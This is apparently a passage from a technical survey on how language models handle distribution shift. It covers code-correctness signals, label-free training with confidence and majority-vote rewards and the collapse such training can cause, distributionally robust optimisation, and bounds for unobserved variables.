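Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried these methods on newer models and a messier task. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote up to ten programs per problem, then judged each with a single "Yes" or "No". The study predicted both whether this verdict was right and whether the program passed its tests.

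The language shift used the same set of problems in Python, C++ and Java, with separate problems for training and testing the predictors. The benchmark shift went between LiveCodeBench, which contains competition problems, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The study also tested a value probe, which finds the signals that control the verdict and measures how clearly they indicate "Yes" or "No". It needs no extra runs once those signals have been found, whereas simulation used 16 per program. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder, with the benchmark columns showing predictors trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench:

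| Method | Verdict, same language | Verdict, new language | Verdict, new benchmark | Program, new language | Program, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.755 | 0.650 |
| Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.790 | 0.656 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.806 | 0.644 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.810 | 0.642 |

For verdicts in a new language, the value probe beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). On gpt-oss, however, neither causal method was significantly ahead. On the new benchmark, all three trained methods did worse than output confidence at predicting Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, and slightly worse than chance.

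One possible reason for the weaker results is that the hypothesis here includes little about how a model checks code beyond the assumption that some internal signal determines the verdict. Such a signal can determine a wrong verdict as well as a right one. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the signal produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but the value probe predicted correctness no better than it did using random parts of the model's signals.

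The scores for programs also overstate how well the methods distinguish good code from bad. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, AUROC under language shift fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method and both models. Without a shift, a probe given only the problem, before Qwen3-Coder wrote any code, scored 0.891, while one also given the program scored 0.886. The methods therefore mostly detect hard problems. They can help users decide which problems need extra checks, but not which of several solutions to the same problem to choose.

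Agreement across samples did not help much either. Campos and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal signals were across several programs for the same problem, then used that similarity to predict whether at least half of the programs would pass. This method needs no labels, but its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder on the three languages was only 0.528. Averaging output confidence over the same programs gave an AUROC of 0.775 in a new language, without using correctness labels from that language.

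## Confidence and agreement as training rewards

Developers can measure a model's confidence and agreement without labels, so they can train the model to increase either one, even on the questions they will later use to test it. Training on either reward has produced large gains in mathematics. However, long training on large datasets usually produces a model that gives wrong answers confidently and consistently.

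### Training a model to be more certain

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy minimisation adjusts a model's weights to lower the entropy of its own answers, which makes it more confident in them. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, but if they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33. This training should help if the model is usually right when it is confident.

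Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested two versions of entropy minimisation. The direct version samples one answer per prompt and lowers the entropy of its tokens by gradient descent. The reinforcement-learning version samples four answers per prompt and gives higher rewards to those with lower entropy. They used 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts, with a different 7-billion-parameter model for each subject. As controls, they trained on labelled prompts using ordinary fine-tuning and two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO.

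| Training | Labels? | Average of five mathematics tests (%) | Average of two coding tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Direct entropy minimisation | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reward for low token entropy | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Reward for agreement between answers | No | 40.7 | – |

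Training with the entropy reward did about as well as training with labels. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement-learning run, so the table doesn't show the effect of longer training.

The gains depended heavily on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy minimisation raised the average mathematics score by less than 1 point, while RLOO with labels raised it by about 6. Entropy minimisation also barely improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy at predicting individual people's values, from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

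### A reward calculation with eight answers

Majority-vote training replaces the missing label with the model's most common answer:

1. Sample several answers to a question.
2. Take the most common one as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.
4. Subtract the average reward from each reward. The result is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

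Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model answers eight times:

| | Majority right | Majority wrong | Majority wrong, answers scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 9 | 15, 15, 12, 9, 7, 3, 20, 31 |
| Answer that gets the reward | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Average reward | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of the correct answer | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
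| Rewards that true labels would also give | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The average reward is the same in the first two cases, but training makes the correct answer more likely in the first and less likely in the second. Reward accuracy is the last row as a share of all rewards. It can be high even when the label is wrong, because the wrong answers are scattered, so most of them don't match the label and correctly get a reward of 0.

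*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's sampled answers for matching the majority answer. When the majority answer is wrong and the other samples are scattered across different wrong answers, those samples still correctly receive no reward. The paper calls this a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The paper uses this to explain why training works on hard problems. The explanation is incomplete, because when the wrong answers are scattered, the only answer that training makes more likely is still a wrong one.

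### Training on the test questions

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions of a benchmark, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table shows accuracy before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
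|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions. As a control, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, and TTRL reached nearly the same accuracy. This result shows only that a model can improve on a fixed set of questions it has trained on.

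In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Peak test accuracy was about double the base model's for all three training sets. For two of them, it matched the accuracy from training with true labels.

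### How the reward and accuracy come apart

On the third training set, DAPO, which contains about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the majority-vote reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximises the reward, since identical answers always agree.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on DAPO. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true labels. Later, the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell. For example, if all eight answers to a problem are the same wrong number, the average reward is 1 and reward accuracy is 0.

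They also tested four confidence rewards, tuning each one separately. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or a reward called self-certainty degraded more slowly. Performance eventually fell in nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

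He et al. explain this as sharpening, in which training makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. If each round doubles the odds of that answer, its probability rises from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%, whether or not the answer is right. Of 25 runs that each trained on a single problem with an entropy reward, only three changed whether the model's top answer was correct.

Taking more samples does not solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish votes that are wrong because of unlucky sampling from votes that are wrong because the model favours a wrong answer. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine samples is wrong 27% of the time and a vote of 65 about 5%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same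 votes are wrong 73% and about 95% of the time. In He and colleagues' experiments, training with 16 or 32 samples per problem collapsed within about 220 steps, while training with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass over the data.

### Why larger training sets are riskier

He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon gives the same answer every time to each problem in a small set. Every advantage is then zero, so training stops changing the weights. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ.

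Sharpening each problem separately doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to all of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the cause is a preference shared across problems, such as a bias towards a particular number. In a simplified model with two possible answers, training on N problems gives each problem's own parameter only 1/N of the updates, but every update affects the shared parameter. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow. Collapse begins at about

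N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger when the model is less certain at the start. With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and votes of three answers, the limit is about 900 problems if the model initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, and about 340 if it gives them 55% of the time.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the transformer collapsed more often than the theory predicted, so developers can't yet use the theory to work out how many problems are safe.

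### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO with labels and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step. Two of their other remedies need no labels:

- **Fixed labels.** They took majority votes from the base model once, before training, and never updated them. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, although wrong labels stayed wrong.
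- **Easier problems.** They trained only on the third of DAPO where the base model's answers agreed most. This considerably delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with true labels.

Other methods try to keep answers diverse. After *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) added a reward for novel reasoning, the variety and length of answers recovered, as did accuracy on AIME 2025. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) gave a bonus to rare answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. This prevented collapse and raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts, but lowered the accuracy of single answers. They also proved that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority. Ding's diversity bonus stopped the bias towards one answer, but the transformer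 then collapsed in another way and lost accuracy.

Correcting a wrong majority requires outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a software tool to check answers before the vote decides the reward. *TraPO* (2025) uses a few labelled problems to help select reliable unlabelled ones, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) chooses which problems are most worth labelling. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), small models collapsed when trained on school mathematics without verified rewards, and adding those rewards prevented the collapse. On three years of AIME problems, a model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 17.5% with both kinds of reward, 15.6% with only the label-free reward and 12.3% with only the verified one.

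### New ability or better use of an old one?

The best evidence that training adds new ability is that trained models can beat the base model's majority vote. He et al. report that a majority vote over 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of problems, while single answers after TTRL were right 68.1% of the time. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the scores match Zuo et al.'s results for AMC.) Training therefore did more than teach the model to repeat its original majority answers.

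Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish and format answers, though. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 32.5% on the second hardest, so difficulty alone can't explain its failures. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise found especially large gains in Qwen mathematics models that had scored near zero because they did not follow instructions.

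Training on wrong answers can also help. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on these problems made the model more consistent in its wrong answers to them, but it improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. It can't have learned the right solutions from wrong labels, so training must have strengthened a useful ability it already had. Even the opposite objective, raising entropy, can work for a while. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses a result in which doing this, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by about 25%.

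Leaked test questions may also explain some of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced Qwen's gains from spurious rewards mainly to MATH-500 problems in its training data. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Leakage can't explain every result, because *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports gains in a 7-billion-weight model pre-trained from scratch on data without test questions. That training used one unlabelled example and about ten steps, which is very little for learning a new skill.

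The gains extend to questions outside the training set, but mostly to similar ones. Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its scores on others, and the doubling of accuracy that Shafayat and colleagues report was on problems outside the training sets. Most of these tests, however, are mathematics competitions with short final answers, so the shift is small. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* provides some evidence from broader subjects. It reports that minimising entropy over the meanings of answers, instead of their tokens, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 32.1% to 50.1%. On LiveCodeBench, which regularly adds new coding problems, Agarwal and colleagues' direct method lowered accuracy from 18.4% to 17.2%, while their token-entropy reward raised it to 24.5%. They suggest that the direct method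 failed because the new problems differ from the pre-training data, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward improved accuracy on the same problems.

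## Training against the worst-case distribution

Confidence and agreement come from a model's own answers, so rewarding them gives the model no information about how its data might change. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), developers specify a set of distributions the model might face, then train it to do well on the worst of them. DRO has worked in small experiments where the specified set matched the actual shift, but in pre-training, giving every source of text equal weight has often worked as well or better.

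### The objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution. DRO minimises the highest average loss over a set of distributions P:

minimise over w: max over p in P of [average loss on data from p]

Here w stands for the model's weights. If new data follow a distribution in P, their average loss cannot exceed the maximum over P, but there is no such limit for other distributions. SAM has the same form, but its maximum is over nearby weights instead of distributions.

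In group DRO, developers divide the training data into named groups, and P contains every mixture of those groups:

minimise over w: max over q of Σ q_g × L_g(w)

L_g is the average loss on group g, and the group weights q_g add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

Suppose 80% of the training data are news and 20% are reviews:

| | Loss on news | Loss on reviews | Average at 80:20 | Worst group | Average at 50:50 |
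|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.40 | 4.0 | 3.00 |
| Model B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.48 | 3.2 | 2.75 |

Ordinary training favours model A and group DRO favours model B. Model B has the lower average loss only if reviews make up more than about 27% of the new data, so A is the better choice for developers who know that the proportions won't change.

### Updating the group weights

Training usually alternates between the group weights and the model:

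1. Compute the average loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model to lower the weighted loss.

With η = 0.5 and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.2, model A's losses give 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 for news and 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for reviews. Dividing by the sum gives new weights of 0.60 and 0.40. If the next model update turns A into B, the weights become 0.48 and 0.52. The weight on reviews keeps rising as long as reviews have the higher loss.

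The method stops adjusting the group weights once a model fits every group's training data perfectly, because both losses are then zero and step 2 multiplies both weights by 1. This happens even if the model gets 95% of new articles right but only 60% of new reviews. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO fails in large networks for this reason. When they added a strong penalty on the size of the model's weights, or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on a sentence-inference task and two image tasks. For language models, this problem is more likely in fine-tuning on a small dataset than in pre-training, where models rarely fit their data perfectly.

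### How wide the set should be

An early language-model experiment shows that choosing too wide a set can hurt performance. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained small transformers on Yelp reviews and tested them on new reviews. Perplexity was 32 after training on Yelp alone, but 43 when the training data also included nine times as much news text.

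Topic CVaR sorts sentences into ten topics and limits how much each topic's share of the data can grow. With the parameter α set to 0.2, a share can grow at most fivefold. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, with the highest loss on the smallest topic and the lowest on the largest. The worst allowed mixture gives the smallest topic its limit of 50%, gives the remaining 50% to the middle topic, and leaves out the largest.

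Some topics are harder to predict than others however good the model is, so Oren and colleagues subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss from the model's loss on that topic. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news.

Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points when the training mixture was 90% news. It also lowered perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. It raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training data were all Yelp and there was no shift. When the researchers let the worst case be any collection of sentences instead of whole topics, perplexity rose above 80, because it could then consist entirely of garbled sentences unlike any real test data.

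### Pre-training mixtures

A data mixture gives the probability of drawing each training example from each source, such as books, code or web pages. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* distinguishes static mixtures, which stay fixed, from dynamic ones, which change during training. *DoReMi* (2023) uses group DRO on small models to find a static mixture for a large one:

1. Train a small reference model on equal amounts of each source.
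2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model and counting negative values as zero.
3. Average the group weights over this second run.
4. Train the large model on the resulting mixture.

If the reference model's loss is 1.2 on code and 3.0 on news, and the second model's is 1.5 and 3.0, only code has an excess loss. Code's share of the training mixture therefore rises, even though news has the higher loss. *DoReMi* reports that the mixture carried over to models 30 times larger and made training on the Pile 2.6 times faster.

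Later comparisons are less favourable to DoReMi. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources and measured average perplexity across the sources. Compared with equal weights, DoReMi lowered perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three combinations but raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points on the others. The two largest increases were on combinations that mixed code with web text. Chen and colleagues point out that DoReMi changes each source's weight according to that source's own excess loss and ignores how training on one source affects the loss on another. Their method, which estimates these effects, lowered perplexity relative to equal weights on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. Because it minimises average loss, its success is not evidence for worst-case training.

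Qiao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, compared equal and DoReMi weights on models with a billion weights, each trained on 25 billion tokens. They grouped the documents in four ways and tested the models on 16 tasks:

| Grouping | Accuracy with equal weights (%) | Accuracy with DoReMi weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES clusters | 41.6 | 40.3 |
| K-means clusters | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Document format | 41.3 | 40.3 |
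| Topic | 40.8 | 40.8 |

DoReMi was never clearly better, although Qiao and colleagues trained only one model per cell. They suggest that it gives more weight to groups such as badly scanned text and code templates, which have high losses but contribute little to the tests. This resembles the garbled-sentence problem in topic CVaR, but here it's only a possible explanation.

Both comparisons measure average performance, so they could miss a gain on the worst source. But most developers want good average performance, and when they know the target task, they can optimise for that task directly. In *DUET* (2025), a data mixture tuned with feedback from the target task did better than DoReMi's mixture, which was weighted more evenly because DoReMi could not use that feedback.

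### Preference tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. It widens the margin, which is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the change in the rejected answer's, all multiplied by a constant.

Researchers disagree about which part of these data should vary in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses changes in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the preference labels, on the grounds that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and answers but not the noise in human preferences. The WDPO method from *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the whole distribution vary.

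*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines three kinds of protection. It reweights groups of examples, shifts each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the loss, and assumes that up to a share ρ of the preference labels could be flipped. The last assumption adds a penalty of ρ × margin to the loss whenever the margin is positive. In plain DPO a larger margin always lowers the loss, but with the penalty the loss is lowest at a margin of ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.05 this is 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the preferred answer.

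They tested the method on preferences built from a dataset of emotional messages. The combined shift changed the proportions of the groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the rule that determined which answer was better. The table shows how often a model with 0.5 billion weights ranked the two answers correctly:

| Training | ID average (%) | ID worst group (%) | Shifted average (%) | Shifted worst group (%) |
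|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, group weights only | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, altered prompts only | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, label penalty only | 85.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| Full TPO | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Full TPO cut the drop under shift from 4.3 points to 1.7 without lowering in-distribution accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to come from altering the prompts. Group weights alone did slightly worse than DPO under the combined shift, and they raised worst-group accuracy by just 0.6 points when only the group proportions changed.

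The results also depend on the model. On a Llama model with a billion weights, worst-group accuracy under the combined shift was 82.6% for plain DPO, 81.2% for WDPO and 79.1% for Dr.DPO, another robust method. Robust training can therefore do worse than ordinary training even under the kind of shift it is meant to handle. The test also favours TPO, because each part of the shift closely matches one of TPO's three protections.

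### Reinforcement learning

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model had recently solved them in at least one of eight attempts. They tested two methods separately against a GRPO baseline. One gives groups with higher training loss more weight in each update. The other varies the number of attempts per problem between groups while keeping the average at four.

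All the training problems were mathematical, so GPQA's science questions are the clearest OOD test. These are the average accuracies of single answers:

| Weights | GRPO (%) | Reweighted groups (%) | Reallocated attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 26.4 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 35.5 | 40.9 | 38.5 |
| 8 billion | 42.3 | 43.8 | 43.3 |

Both methods also improved most of the mathematics scores. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, reweighting raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. Panaganti and colleagues report scores from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to overstate performance and makes small differences hard to interpret.

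The gains may come more from focusing training on problems the model can learn from than from protecting against the worst case. GRPO's advantages are all zero when every answer to a problem is wrong, so a large group weight has no effect. Reweighting can therefore strengthen learning only on problems the model solves some of the time. Reallocating attempts also helped without giving hard groups extra weight in the objective, which fits this explanation.

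### Groups that hide the shift

Group DRO can't protect against a shift that changes the data within each group. Suppose the film-review classifier uses only star ratings, and the ratings are misleading for 5% of the training reviews. If developers group reviews by genre and every genre contains the same 5%, the classifier's error is 5% on every genre and on any mixture of genres, so group DRO doesn't reveal the problem. If they put the reviews with misleading ratings in a separate group, the classifier's error on that group is 100%, and group DRO strongly favours using the wording instead. But developers would already have to know about the problem to identify those reviews.

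Standard corrections for distribution shift have a similar limitation, because they correct only for features that the model observes. They weight each training example by how common its features are in the new data divided by how common they are in the training data. If long reviews make up 20% of the training data and 40% of the new data, each long review gets a weight of 2.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, by Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, describes two kinds of unobserved variable. Some are not in the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text but missing from the numerical features a model extracts from it. If either kind affects the loss and changes between the training data and the new data, the corrected estimate is biased.

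Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of reviews by casual viewers and 40% of reviews by critics. Critics wrote 20% of the training reviews but write 60% of the new ones. If the observed features look the same for both kinds of writer, every weight is 1 and the estimated error stays at 16%, the error rate on the training mix. The true error on the new reviews is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%.

### A bound for unobserved variables

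Lin and colleagues start from a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines the example weights with a second model that predicts the loss from the observed features:

estimate = training average of [weight × (loss − predicted loss)] + average predicted loss on the new data

With all the relevant variables, this estimate is correct if either the weights or the predicted losses are correct. They then add the largest bias that unobserved variables of a given strength could cause:

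worst-case loss = estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The five factors are:

- **σ** is the typical error in predicting the loss from the observed features. In the example it is 0.367.
- **ν** is the root mean square of the example weights, here 1.
- **C_Y** is the square root of the share of the remaining variation in loss that the missing variables would explain. Here it is 0.327.
- **C_D** measures how much the missing variables would change the weights. Its square is the proportional rise in the mean squared weight. Knowing the writer would give critics a weight of 3 and casual viewers 0.5, which raises the mean square from 1 to 2, so C_D is 1.
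- **ρ** measures how closely the missing variables' effects on loss and on the weights go together. Here it is 1, because both depend only on the type of writer.

The product is 0.12, so the worst-case error is 16% + 12% = 28%, which equals the true figure. Developers can estimate σ and ν from data but must assume the other three. If they assumed half the true strength, they would get 22%. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by hiding some known features, or adding richer ones, and measuring the effect. The bound also assumes that the relation between input and loss stays the same once all the missing variables are known, so it does not cover every concept shift.

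They applied the bound to GPT-4.1's answers on MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of MATH problems. Some alterations keep the method of solution and others change it. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both kinds, and more so when the method changed. As they raised the assumed strength of the missing variables, the bound came to match the true performance. This shows that the bound can describe the estimate's error, but not that it can predict it, because finding the matching strength requires the true answers.

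The matching strength can still show how well a set of features captures a shift. It was much larger for the problems that needed a new solution method. On those problems, features from older models such as BERT barely distinguished the altered problems from the originals, while GPT-4.1 distinguished them clearly and had the smallest upper limit on the missing strength.

### Training on the bound

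Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss, with the doubly robust estimate alone as a baseline. These were linear models on word-based features, not language models:

- **Amazon reviews.** They trained on reviews of musical instruments, tested on office products and hid randomly chosen features in 100 runs. Because they had generated the labels themselves, they knew the true strength of the hidden features. The advantage over the baseline grew with that strength.
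- **EmoBank.** The task was to predict how positive readers found a sentence. Training sentences came from writers who meant to sound positive, and test sentences from writers who meant to sound negative. Performance improved until the assumed strength (ρ × C_Y × C_D) reached about 0.8, then declined.
- **Hate speech.** They trained on comments from Reddit and tested on comments from Gab, another social network. Performance peaked at a strength of about 0.06 and then declined.

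The paper shows the size of these gains only in graphs. The best strength was about 13 times larger for EmoBank than for hate speech, so a value that works on one shift could make training far too conservative on another. The main practical difficulty is choosing the strength without labels from the new distribution.

The gains may also come simply from more cautious predictions. For regression and classification, the paper derives a version of the bound in which the second model predicts the label instead of the loss. The added term then grows with the size of the trained model's outputs, much like an ordinary penalty that keeps predictions small. The experiments do not include a baseline with a tuned penalty of that kind, so they can't separate this effect from the benefit of accounting for missing variables.
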